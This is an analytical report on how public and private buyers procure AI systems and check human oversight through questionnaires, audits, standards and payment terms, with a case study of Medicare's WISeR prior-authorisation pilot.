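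### AI that writes and grades the answers

Both vendors and buyers can now use AI to handle questionnaires. Wolfia's *What human oversight exists for AI-driven decisions?* (2026) offers vendors an "expert answer" to adapt. It recommends oversight in proportion to a decision's impact, from spot checks to mandatory approval, with a record of who is accountable. The advice is sensible, but a vendor could use it to write a fluent answer without changing its product.

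For buyers, the software company ProcessUnity sells a tool that extracts information from the documents a vendor submits and drafts answers to up to 209 control questions for an analyst. In August, EDUCAUSE (2026) held an online session on the use of generative AI to analyse HECVAT answers and draft follow-up questions, and on the risks of doing so. These examples show that both sides have easy access to such tools, but not how many organisations use them.

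AI could improve the review of vendor questionnaires by reading every attachment, which a tired analyst won't, and pointing out where an answer contradicts an attached policy. But it can also state confidently that a control exists only because a well-written policy describes it. Much like the claims reviewer, the analyst who approves that finding has a recommendation on the screen, a long queue and little reason to open the documents. A buyer that uses such a tool should occasionally give it a vendor file with a known gap, to check whether the analyst notices the gap if the tool misses it.

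### What questionnaires do well

Colleges and their vendors can use version 4.1.6 of EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* (HECVAT), a shared questionnaire, for free. SaltyCloud counts more than 250 institutions that use it. State of AI estimates that a vendor spends 20 to 40 hours on each questionnaire. That figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests why vendors like to reuse their answers. The University of Massachusetts system encourages vendors to keep a completed HECVAT ready to speed up purchases.

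A shared form also makes vendors' answers easier to compare than sales presentations would be. If three claims vendors answer the same question about their override functions, the insurer can quickly see that two of the functions stop the letter and the third only adds a flag.

Perhaps the strongest argument for questionnaires is that vendors often don't volunteer information. Johnson and colleagues found that vendors did not report basic information unless cities asked for it. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk that it would give false information. In another city, a vendor that was open about the limits of its drone technology helped staff write rules against using it where its accuracy was low.

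Buyers also have more influence when they ask together, because a vendor can ignore one city more easily than a form that hundreds of agencies recognise. San José started the GovAI Coalition after vendors hesitated to answer its questions about privacy and data, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* page. About 50 agencies attended the first meeting in November 2023, and GovAI Coalition (2025) slides report more than 850 member agencies by August 2025.

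Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as a test. For example, the answer about "mandatory human review" will disappoint an agency that treats it as a control, but the agency may learn a great deal by asking who reviews, how many outputs they see and what they have caught. The buyer needs somebody with time to ask these questions and a way to check the replies, such as a trial with its own staff. Many buyers accept certificates instead of answers, which saves time but leaves an auditor to ask the same questions.

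### Purchases that skip the questionnaire

All this applies only to purchases that reach someone who sends a questionnaire. From interviews held between December 2023 and June 2024, Johnson and colleagues concluded that most AI in the seven cities was not bought or acquired through a formal solicitation. They based this on employees' accounts, not on a count of purchases, and employees in some cities could not see what other departments had bought.

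Small purchases often escape review because cities set their thresholds by price. A procurement director said the thresholds were meant to "triage risk" by treating the most expensive projects as the riskiest. Price is a poor measure of risk for AI, though it works tolerably well for school buses. Suppose a city reviews purchases above $10,000 a year, and a benefits office buys 30 subscriptions to a writing assistant at $20 a month each. The total is $7,200 a year, so a manager can pay with a city purchasing card. If each caseworker uses the tool to summarise 15 applicants' letters a day, it will process about 100,000 letters a year without anyone having asked how the caseworkers check the summaries.

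Free tools, trials and donations can avoid review because there is nothing to pay. In one city, an employee used a free transcription service that collected data without proper consent, which could have exposed information about residents. The cities generally accepted the vendor's standard terms for free and low-cost products, and would have found it hard to negotiate an override function or access to logs even if they had thought to ask.

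Another way to avoid a questionnaire is to adopt a contract that another government has already negotiated, a practice known as piggybacking. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) reports that in a 2023 dataset of over 600 AI contracts, states made more than four in five through a single cooperative platform. The state that first negotiated a contract may well have sent the vendor a thorough questionnaire, but the answers would describe that state's staff and workload, and later buyers often adopt the contract unchanged.

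Kim and Kesari also classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They found that 77 per cent were boilerplate and 2.4 per cent dealt with fairness and accountability. That is about 90 provisions, so at least 125 of the contracts had none. Their categories did not include human review, and they counted clauses without measuring quality, though one strict clause on overrides could be worth more than ten vague ones. Still, the figures suggest that the contracts other governments copy seldom make up for questions that buyers did not ask vendors.

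Vendors also add AI to software that a buyer already has. Vendors complete HECVAT's AI section only if they report AI features in use or planned within twelve months, so the original answers won't cover a feature that a vendor starts to plan a year after the sale. The average contract in the 2023 dataset ran for seven years, long enough for vendors to add such features. Memphis requires a new assessment after a material change, which helps only if the vendor reports the change. Employees told Johnson and colleagues that some vendors refused to let cities opt out of new AI features. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but others could not as easily give up software that whole departments relied on.

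M-25-22, the federal acquisition memorandum, sensibly exempts AI features in common commercial products. An agency that had to assess every spelling checker and search box would have less time for systems that decide benefits. Whether a feature is harmless still depends on how people use it. A "summarise" button in an email program does little harm on a newsletter, but if an officer uses it on a claimant's appeal and reads only the summary, it becomes part of a decision that the agency would otherwise have to oversee.

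Some cities therefore review AI regardless of price. Three of the seven had set up an AI review, separate from formal procurement, that could cover free and cheap tools. One city sent anything involving an outside company, including donations, through a central procurement review. These arrangements depend on staff reporting what they want to use and on reviewers having the authority to refuse it.

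Requiring a full questionnaire for every $20 subscription would waste time and tempt staff to hide what they use. Kim and Kesari describe how San José avoids this by sorting requests by risk. The city's privacy office approves low-risk systems quickly and requires a FactSheet only for high-risk ones, which also go through an impact assessment, testing and monitoring. The sorting depends on how accurately the department describes its use of the tool. A claims office that requested a tool "to summarise letters" might well get quick approval, even if its reviewers then decided claims from the summaries alone.

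## What standards, certificates and audits check

A vendor can often send a certificate or an auditor's report instead of answering every question on a buyer's form. The buyer then relies on someone else's check and needs to know what it covered. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence to decide how far an organisation fulfils the "audit criteria". The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, a European quality management standard for AI, uses the same definition. An auditor therefore checks an organisation against existing criteria. If the criterion is that a trained person reviews each denial, a claims office can meet it with a reviewer who misses most of the errors.

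### One control at three levels

Auditors call a safeguard such as this review a control. They may check that it exists, that its design suits its purpose, or that it worked over a period. A measured result, the fourth thing a questionnaire can ask for, is not a standard part of an audit.

| What the auditor checks | Evidence the auditor could accept for "a trained person reviews each denial" | What could still be wrong |
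|---|---|---|
| Existence | The written policy, the reviewers' names and job descriptions, their training certificates, a screenshot of the approval button | Nobody follows the policy |
| Design | A demonstration that no letter goes out before a reviewer acts, the contents of the screen, the training material, the number of claims per shift | Reviewers approve claims without reading them |
| Operation over a period | A complete list of denials, the log entry for each one in a sample, training records valid on those dates, an account of any missed reviews | Reviewers read the claims and still miss the errors |

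To check the design, an auditor usually follows one insurance claim from the recommendation to the letter. A careful auditor would ask whether anyone can read a file in the two minutes the insurer allows. But the written control sets no minimum review time, so the insurer can reply that two minutes counts as a review, and the auditor has no criterion for disagreeing.

To check operation, the auditor might pick 40 denials at random from the past six months. If the log shows that a trained reviewer made a decision on each one before the date of the denial letter, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 7.2 per cent of all denials were issued without the review. That is decent evidence that the reviews took place, but the result would be the same if the reviewer had spent eight seconds on each.

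The auditor could also repeat the reviewer's work on the same 40 files. This gives limited information about the reviewer, because most of the system's recommendations are right. Suppose the system recommends 1,000 denials, of which 60 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors lets 12 wrong denials through, and one who catches 20 per cent lets 48 through. If neither overturns a correct denial, a sample of 40 letters will contain no wrong denials about 60 per cent of the time with the good reviewer and 14 per cent of the time with the poor one. A sample with no wrong denials therefore suggests a good reviewer but doesn't prove it. The auditor also needs to know insurance well enough to recognise a wrong denial. Planting errors would measure the reviewer's performance more clearly for the same effort, but an auditor has little reason to do so unless the criteria include a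 catch rate.

The word "effectiveness" in an audit report can mislead buyers. ISO defines it as the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved", and the draft of EN 18286 repeats this definition. An insurer that plans to review every denial is effective in this sense if it does so, while one that plans to catch 80 per cent of wrong denials has to measure the share it catches. Both could hold the same certificate, so a buyer that wants an audit to measure human review should make that share one of the planned results before the audit.

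*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle a requirement that human oversight be effective. Checklists take few resources but may pass oversight that doesn't work, while experiments with real overseers take more resources and their results apply only to the setting tested.

### What the main standards require

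The main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), requires an organisation to assess its AI risks, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. The organisation compares its controls with a reference list of 38 and may leave out any of these if it can justify doing so. None of the 38 is specifically about human oversight, although the guidance on responsible use suggests having reviewers who check outputs and can override decisions. The organisation also decides what to measure, which could be the share of wrong denials that reviewers catch or the share of reviewers who finished a course.

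Outside certifiers audit an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001 in two stages, return at least once a year and renew the certificate after three years. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the published standards. That standard sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. Competent auditors are more likely to notice badly designed human review, but 42006 does not add a test of the reviewers to 42001.

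A certificate also covers only its stated scope. A vendor's certificate for software development, for example, does not cover how the insurer's own staff review claims. The insurer should read the scope and ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor adopted and explains why it left others out.

Many software vendors already send buyers a SOC 2 report, for which accountants examine the vendor's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. All SOC 2 reports cover security, and the vendor chooses whether to add other subjects, such as "processing integrity" (whether processing is complete and accurate).

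SOC 2 reports commonly include a list of controls that the vendor expects its customers to run. If the claims vendor puts human review on that list, its auditor does not test the review but assumes that the insurer performs it. The insurer could then receive a clean report whose conclusion depends partly on its own reviewers. If the vendor employed the reviewers, the auditor could test their work as one of the vendor's controls, but only against a target that the vendor had set.

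Buyers also cite two good-practice documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. It calls for organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight and operator proficiency. A thorough organisation might measure how many errors people catch as part of that assessment, but another might only record that a committee had discussed the process. IEEE 3119, a 2025 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, covers the steps in buying AI: defining the problem, evaluating vendors and their systems, and writing and monitoring the contract. The insurer could include a catch rate at several of these steps, but it would have to choose the figure itself.

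### European and international standards on human oversight

European harmonised standards have more legal force. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they translate legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a vendor that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from CEN-CENELEC, the standards bodies that wrote it. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October with a Commission decision in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. BSI, the British standards body, promotes it in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) as a way to "embed human oversight" and gain a presumption of conformity.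 But EN 18286 covers the vendor's quality management system, and none of the clause headings in the October 2025 draft mentions human oversight. A vendor could follow the standard and still have to show separately that its product meets Article 14.

That draft defines quality as compliance with the duties that the Act places on providers. ISO/IEC 42001 gives an organisation much more freedom to set its own objectives, so it is an awkward substitute for the draft. National bodies adopted 42001 as a European standard in 2026, as SIST's *Information technology* (2026) shows for Slovenia, but adoption alone gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. A vendor that advertises "EN ISO/IEC 42001" may therefore mislead a buyer.

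The standard written for Article 14, prEN 18229-3, was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, is more specific than anything in 42001, with clauses on reaction time, overload, and separate functions to disregard, override and reverse an output. One clause is titled "Testing for automation bias". The section on automation bias fits on one page, and the clause's title doesn't make clear whether the test must involve people or whether there is a pass mark. A buyer should check both points when the final text appears.

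The public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes its main audience as organisations that place AI systems on the market, so it will probably affect the caseworker's screen more than her workload. It may influence staffing somewhat, because it includes clauses on measures that the vendor specifies for the buyer to carry out. VDE, a German engineering association, described plans for an earlier version in which the vendor's instructions would include competency requirements for the system's overseers.

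ISO and its sister organisation IEC are also writing a standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. Its 2025 draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, is meant for all types of organisation. Comments on the draft closed on 16 February 2026, and Portail Qualité still listed the standard as under development in July. Because the standard is guidance, it would give buyers useful wording but no test for vendors to pass.

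| Document | What it offers | Does passing require a measure of reviewer performance? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certificate for the management system | No, the organisation chooses its measures |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Rules for certifiers | No |
| SOC 2 | An accountant's report on the vendor's controls | No, unless the vendor makes it one of its own controls |
| NIST framework | Voluntary practices | Nothing to pass |
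| IEEE 3119 | A process for buyers | No, but a buyer can add one |
| EN 18286 | A presumption of conformity on quality management | No clause heading on it in the October 2025 draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | Planned support for Article 14 | Unsettled, with a draft clause on testing for automation bias |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Draft guidance | Nothing to pass |

### Symbolic compliance

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt policies, job titles and departments partly because outsiders expect them. These structures bring legitimacy, and with it customers and funding. If following them strictly would disrupt daily work, managers let the work depart from them and avoid inspections that would expose the gap. The insurer has a motive to keep its policy without changing the workload, because giving each claim more time would require paying for more reviewers.

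*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) separates two problems that tend to be lumped together as "symbolic compliance". An organisation may fail to follow its policy, or it may follow the policy faithfully without achieving the policy's purpose. An operating audit can expose an insurer that sends letters without review. It will usually pass an insurer whose reviewers open every claim but miss most of the errors, because the reviewers did what the policy required. The second insurer's managers may sincerely believe that the review works.

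Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) helps explain why auditors do not check results. Power argued, largely from British experience, that auditors who cannot easily judge specialised work check the system for controlling it instead. Organisations respond by producing records that auditors can check. The claims reviewer might have to tick a box marked "documents considered" on every claim, which gives the auditor a complete record but leaves the reviewer a few seconds less to consider the documents. Power's argument is more an interpretation than a measurement, and a buyer would know even less without an audit. Still, the argument gives buyers a reason to ask which records reviewers would keep if they were not audited.

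Lauren Edelman added that organisations can change what the law means in practice. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she described how US employers responded to vague civil rights laws by creating equal opportunity offices and written policies. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence of compliance without asking whether they worked. The "effective" oversight required by Article 14 is similarly vague. If vendors and buyers settle on a trained reviewer and an override button, a regulator with few staff may come to accept these as sufficient.

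According to the European Ombudsman's summary of a complaint, the complainant alleged that AI standard-setting in Europe "remains heavily unbalanced" and that a few participants dominate it. The Commission had replied that the standards committee could not share its minutes with the general public because of personal data and copyright. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

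The allegation of dominance comes from the complainant, and there is evidence against it. Adam Leon Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status on the committee in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, including the European Trade Union Confederation and a network of equality bodies. They can comment on drafts, though countries cast the votes. Companies also know things about their products that nobody else does. But a vendor has good reason to prefer an oversight clause it can satisfy with a design document over one that requires a trial with caseworkers, and outsiders who cannot read the minutes can hardly tell who argued for which.

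### What older certificates achieved

ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO 14001, on environmental management, share 42001's basic structure, and researchers have studied them for decades. Some found what Meyer and Rowan would predict. Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that their use of the standard was largely ceremonial, with the official system separate from much of the daily work.

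Larger statistical studies are more favourable. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, compared over 3,000 US facilities and found that those with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their pollution more than the others, after allowing for the kinds of facility that choose to join. ISO 14001 sets no emission limits, which suggests that a standard can be useful without setting a performance level. Having to name a responsible person, write down a procedure and face a yearly visit may be enough to make some managers fix problems they had ignored.

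*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California and found that those that adopted ISO 9001 survived longer and had faster growth in sales and employment than similar companies without the certificate. The study doesn't show that the adopters' products had fewer faults. A certificate can raise sales simply because customers demand it, so growth is poor evidence that certification reduces faults, which is the question that matters for human review.

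Averages also hide differences in how seriously organisations take a standard. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that the environmental benefit of ISO 14001 depended on the quality of implementation, which a buyer cannot judge from the certificate. The insurer might reasonably prefer a vendor with a 42001 certificate to an otherwise identical one without it, but the certificate would not justify dropping its own trial. Researchers could test ISO 14001 because regulators already collected pollution data from both certified and uncertified plants. No similar data exist on the errors that reviewers miss, so it would be hard to show whether 42001 has a similar benefit.

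Who pays the auditor also affects what the auditor reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual arrangement, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution.

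AI vendors usually choose and pay their own certifiers and SOC 2 auditors. Accreditation bodies and professional rules restrain both groups, so the insurer shouldn't assume they behave like the auditors in Gujarat. But it can copy the cheapest part of the experiment by rechecking a few of the vendor's claims itself.

### Outside audits of six AI companies

Six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, they had signed an accord with the White House in September, when the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the other commitments. Each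 company is also to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when each company also aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors' work.

The auditors may therefore start a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. An auditor could use the month to learn how the company works or to help write the standards, though helping to write them would make it harder to criticise them later. The companies also hire the auditors, as the factories in Gujarat usually did.

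These audits concern how developers monitor and control their models. The claims reviewer works for an insurer, whose vendor may have built its product on one of those models. Even a good audit of the developer would not show what is on her screen, how many claims she handles or whether her rejection stops the letter. It could still help her if, for instance, the auditor found that a model often misreads scanned forms and the developer passed this on. The commitments Stan lists do not include publishing the auditors' findings or sharing them with customers, so an insurer that wants them would have to ask its vendor to obtain them, preferably before signing the contract.

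## How price, payment and liability set the real amount of review

An audit can confirm that the insurer's reviewers look at every claim, but the number of errors they correct depends heavily on how much paid time they have. The bid price limits that time, and the payment and liability terms affect whether anyone has a reason to use it well.

### Five factors

A short multiplication gives the number of errors that reviewers correct in a month:

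errors corrected = cases × error rate × share reviewed × chance of detection × chance the override stands

- Cases are the outputs the system produces in the month. The buyer controls this number when it decides which decisions to send through the system.
- The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong. It depends mainly on the vendor's model, though a buyer can raise it by feeding in files the model handles badly, such as handwritten forms.
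- The share reviewed is the share of wrong outputs that reach a reviewer. If the buyer samples at random, it equals the share of all outputs reviewed. The buyer normally sets it.
- The chance of detection is the probability that a reviewer who sees a wrong output recognises it as wrong. Whoever sets the workload has a great deal of influence here, and so does the vendor, through the screen.
- The chance the override stands is the probability that a correction survives into the final decision. The vendor's software can undo it overnight, or the buyer's managers can refuse to countersign it.

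Because the factors multiply, one low factor can make the result low even when the others are high. If managers reverse nine in ten overrides, a reviewer who spots every error still corrects only a tenth of them. The factors also affect each other, since a reviewer whose manager keeps reversing her overrides will probably check less carefully. The formula leaves out correct outputs that reviewers overturn by mistake, which a buyer has to count separately.

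### Two bids that both promise human review

Suppose the insurer decides to buy the reviewers' work along with the system, and two vendors bid. The figures here are invented. The system handles 12,000 claims a month and gets 600 of them (5 per cent) wrong. Both vendors pay their reviewers $40 an hour.

| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Time per claim | 6 minutes | 72 seconds |
| Reviewer hours a month | 1,200 | 240 |
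| Reviewers' wages a month | $48,000 | $9,600 |
| Share of claims reviewed | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of detection | 70% | 20% |
| Chance the override stands | 90% | 90% |
| Errors corrected | 378 | 108 |
| Errors left | 222 | 492 |

Both vendors can truthfully say that a human reviews every claim. Bid A costs $38,400 more and corrects 270 more errors, which is about $142 per additional error corrected.

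A third vendor could offer the same 240 hours as Bid B but spend them on the fifth of claims where errors are most likely, at six minutes each. If that fifth contains half of the errors, the vendor's reviewers would correct 189 errors, 81 more than under Bid B for the same wages. But this vendor has to answer "no" to the question of whether a human reviews every claim. A solicitation that requires a "yes" would exclude it and accept Bid B. The third bid would also be a risk for the insurer, because nobody would check the other 9,600 claims and the vendor might be wrong about where the errors are.

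The insurer may also do better to spend the money on a more accurate system than on more review. A system with a 2 per cent error rate makes 240 errors a month. With Bid B's hurried review, 197 of them would remain, fewer than Bid A leaves with careful review. The insurer should therefore compare bids on how many errors remain after review rather than how many reviewers correct.

### Why the cheaper bid tends to win

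If the solicitation treats human review as a pass-or-fail requirement, both bids pass and the cheaper one wins. US federal agencies call this method "lowest price technically acceptable". It works well for printer paper, where a buyer gains little from paying for more than the minimum.

A points system can reward better human review and still favor the lower-priced bid. Suppose each vendor also charges $60,000 a month for the software, so that Bid A costs $108,000 and Bid B $69,600. Price is worth 40 of 100 points, and each bid's share of those 40 is the lowest price divided by its own price. Bid B gets all 40 and Bid A gets 25.8. If human review is worth 10 points and the panel gives Bid A all 10 and Bid B only two, Bid A is still about six points behind and can win only by making up the difference on other criteria.

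The people who compare prices may also never see the errors. The saving appears in the procurement department's figures this year, while wrongful denials lead to customer service complaints later, and most of the claimants affected never receive their money.

Once the contract has started, productivity targets can shrink the review further. A manager can see claims closed per hour on a dashboard, but not the errors a reviewer missed. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models this kind of problem. A worker divides her effort between tasks, and effort on one makes effort on the others more tiring. Suppose the claims reviewer earns *a* for an extra unit of effort on speed and *b* for an extra unit on catching errors. In the simplest version, where a unit of either kind tires her equally, she works at both only if *a* equals *b*. Otherwise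 she puts her effort into whichever pays more. If the insurer cannot measure the errors she catches, *b* is zero, and any bonus for speed draws her away from checking.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus in such cases. They assumed that people will do some work without a bonus, so a reviewer on a fixed salary has no financial reason to neglect the files. The insurer accepts somewhat slower review so that the files still get checked.

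The all-or-nothing result holds only if the two kinds of effort are interchangeable, which they rarely are. Many reviewers also take pride in their work and will check a suspicious claim whatever the bonus. The model is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Speed matters to claimants too, since a correct decision that arrives after three months can do as much harm as a wrong one. An insurer that needs a speed target can balance it by finding a way to measure detection, so that *b* is no longer zero.

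The same reasoning applies to the vendor. If the insurer pays for each claim processed, the vendor has to pay a reviewer for a sixth minute on a claim but earns nothing extra for it.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, is trying a stronger and more unusual incentive. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model started in six states on 1 January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers 41 types of service, of which steroid injections for back pain are the most common, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient (prior authorisation). Otherwise, a reviewer checks the claim before Medicare pays it.

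The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has assigned this work to one technology company in each of six states. CMS's *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet* lists Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. CMS chose them through an application process and signed participation agreements with them, so WISeR is not a conventional purchase. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) describes the payment method as a replacement for the "traditional acquisition-based approach". The RFA still served as a solicitation, since it set out what the companies must do and how CMS would pay them.

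CMS pays WISeR participants a share of the spending they avert. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for a refused request is based on Medicare's average spending on that service in the region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and a quality adjustment. The discount allows for claims that Medicare would have denied anyway. The request for applications gives the example of a 3 per cent discount for a service where Medicare's regular contractors used to deny 3 per cent of claims. The methodology provides no payment for an approval.

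If the average cost is $1,000, the discount is 3 per cent, the payment rate is 10 per cent (an invented figure) and there is no quality reduction, the company earns $97 from each refusal. Suppose its software proposes 1,000 refusals and 100 of them are wrong. Each time a clinician corrects a wrong refusal, the company pays for the clinician's time and may lose the $97. On this arithmetic alone, the company does better if its clinicians read quickly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CMS Launches WISeR Model to Curb Medicare Overuse* (2025) warned early on that companies paid this way have an incentive to deny more claims.

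CMS counters this in several ways. A clinician must review every refusal. A doctor may resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. The company receives no more than one payment per patient for a given service and bears the cost of handling every resubmission, so a careless refusal can create unpaid work. It loses the payment if the refusal is overturned on resubmission or appeal. CMS also audits decisions against Medicare's coverage rules, and can cut a company's payments for inaccuracy or lateness or remove it from the pilot.

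The company loses its payment for a wrong refusal only when somebody challenges the refusal. According to the instructions for refusal letters in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025), a doctor who wants to appeal must first provide the treatment, bill for it and have Medicare deny the claim. Resubmitting the request is less risky but takes staff time. If doctors get half of the 100 wrong refusals reversed and give up on the rest, the company keeps 50 payments, or $4,850, that it should not have earned.

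The audits could outweigh that gain, because CMS applies the quality adjustment to all of a company's payments. In the example, the company earns $92,150 from 900 correct refusals and 50 wrong ones that nobody reversed. A fairly modest quality reduction of about 5.3 per cent would cancel the $4,850 gain, provided that the auditors notice the wrong refusals. WISeR goes further than the questionnaires and certificates that most buyers rely on, since its auditors check whether decisions were right as well as whether a review took place.

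CMS requires a clinician for refusals but not for approvals. That makes some sense, because the payment already gives the companies a reason to look for wrongly approved requests, while they need a rule to make them check refusals. But the clinician who has to resist the incentive to refuse is paid by the company that benefits from it. The participant guide, last revised in May 2026, requires the clinician to "confirm" that a request fails the coverage rules. Companies are normally expected to decide within three days, and the guide's description of this step sets no minimum time per case, so a hurried specialist could comply as well as a thorough one. Of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, fitting intentions are probably the most at risk.

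### The arguments over WISeR and its first results

*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that federal officials defend prior authorisation as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs. Their case on waste is substantial. CMS cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unnecessary procedures can also injure patients. The USC Schaeffer Center says the pilot could steer people away from treatments they do not need, though it may also delay some that they do need.

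Medicare spending on five types of outpatient service fell from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023, after CMS required prior authorisation for them. An evaluation of a similar scheme for routine ambulance trips found no harm to quality or access. The results of these earlier programmes support prior authorisation in general but provide little evidence about paying reviewers for refusals. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims are paid the cost of their reviews.

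Cohen (2026), a critic of the experiment, describes widespread delays and denials after its launch, as well as reports of patient harm, in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. Cohen writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued CMS for about 1,000 pages of records. In October the group released more than 800 further pages. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, cite these pages as grounds for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government. Private insurers' use of AI in such reviews had already led to class actions and investigations by Congress (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026, *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*).

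The October records include letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies between January and March. In Hanson's account, Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. CMS learned that Zyter had sent no decision letters. It told Virtix that the company's denial patterns "raise questions" about whether Virtix was following the programme's guidance. It also threatened to withhold money from Innovaccer, whose online portal had missed an extended deadline. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems after a rushed start and said they had not affected clinical review.

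Most of these complaints concern speed and paperwork, which CMS could see from outside within weeks. Only the letter to Virtix touches on whether refusals were correct. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. The letters show a buyer using its contractual powers early, which the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied often could not do.

Innovaccer acknowledges in its slides on the pilot that it could better explain how it uses AI and what it does not use it for. Doctors could more easily judge whether to resubmit after a refusal if they could see which parts of the refusal came from software and which from a clinician.

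The first study of WISeR's effects appeared in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop* reports that, relative to other states, use of steroid injections for back pain fell by 15 per cent and use of other targeted services fell by about 20 per cent. There was no significant change in the use of services that CMS had planned to include but never did, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall.

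The effect on injections shrank from about 21 per cent in the first quarter to 9 per cent in the second. Neprash and Barnett suggest that doctors may have been learning to meet the requirements, or that the companies were sorting out a new process. The CMS letters fit the second explanation. Some of the fall in the first quarter may have come from requests stuck in a queue that neither software nor a clinician had decided.

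Neprash says the study cannot show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the clinicians' reviews work. Use of care would fall if clinicians confirmed only correct refusals, if they signed every refusal, or if doctors stopped requesting approval. To distinguish these explanations, independent specialists would have to decide a random sample of refused requests again without seeing the original outcome. CMS's audits could provide a comparable error rate for each company if CMS published it.

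Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, makes the argument from the viewpoint of employers who pay for health insurance. Prior authorisation for elective procedures without clear evidence of benefit can save money and spare patients side effects, but it causes considerable friction for patients and doctors. Hanson writes that in an April survey, sixteen hospitals in Washington state reported waiting four to eight weeks just for approval of procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

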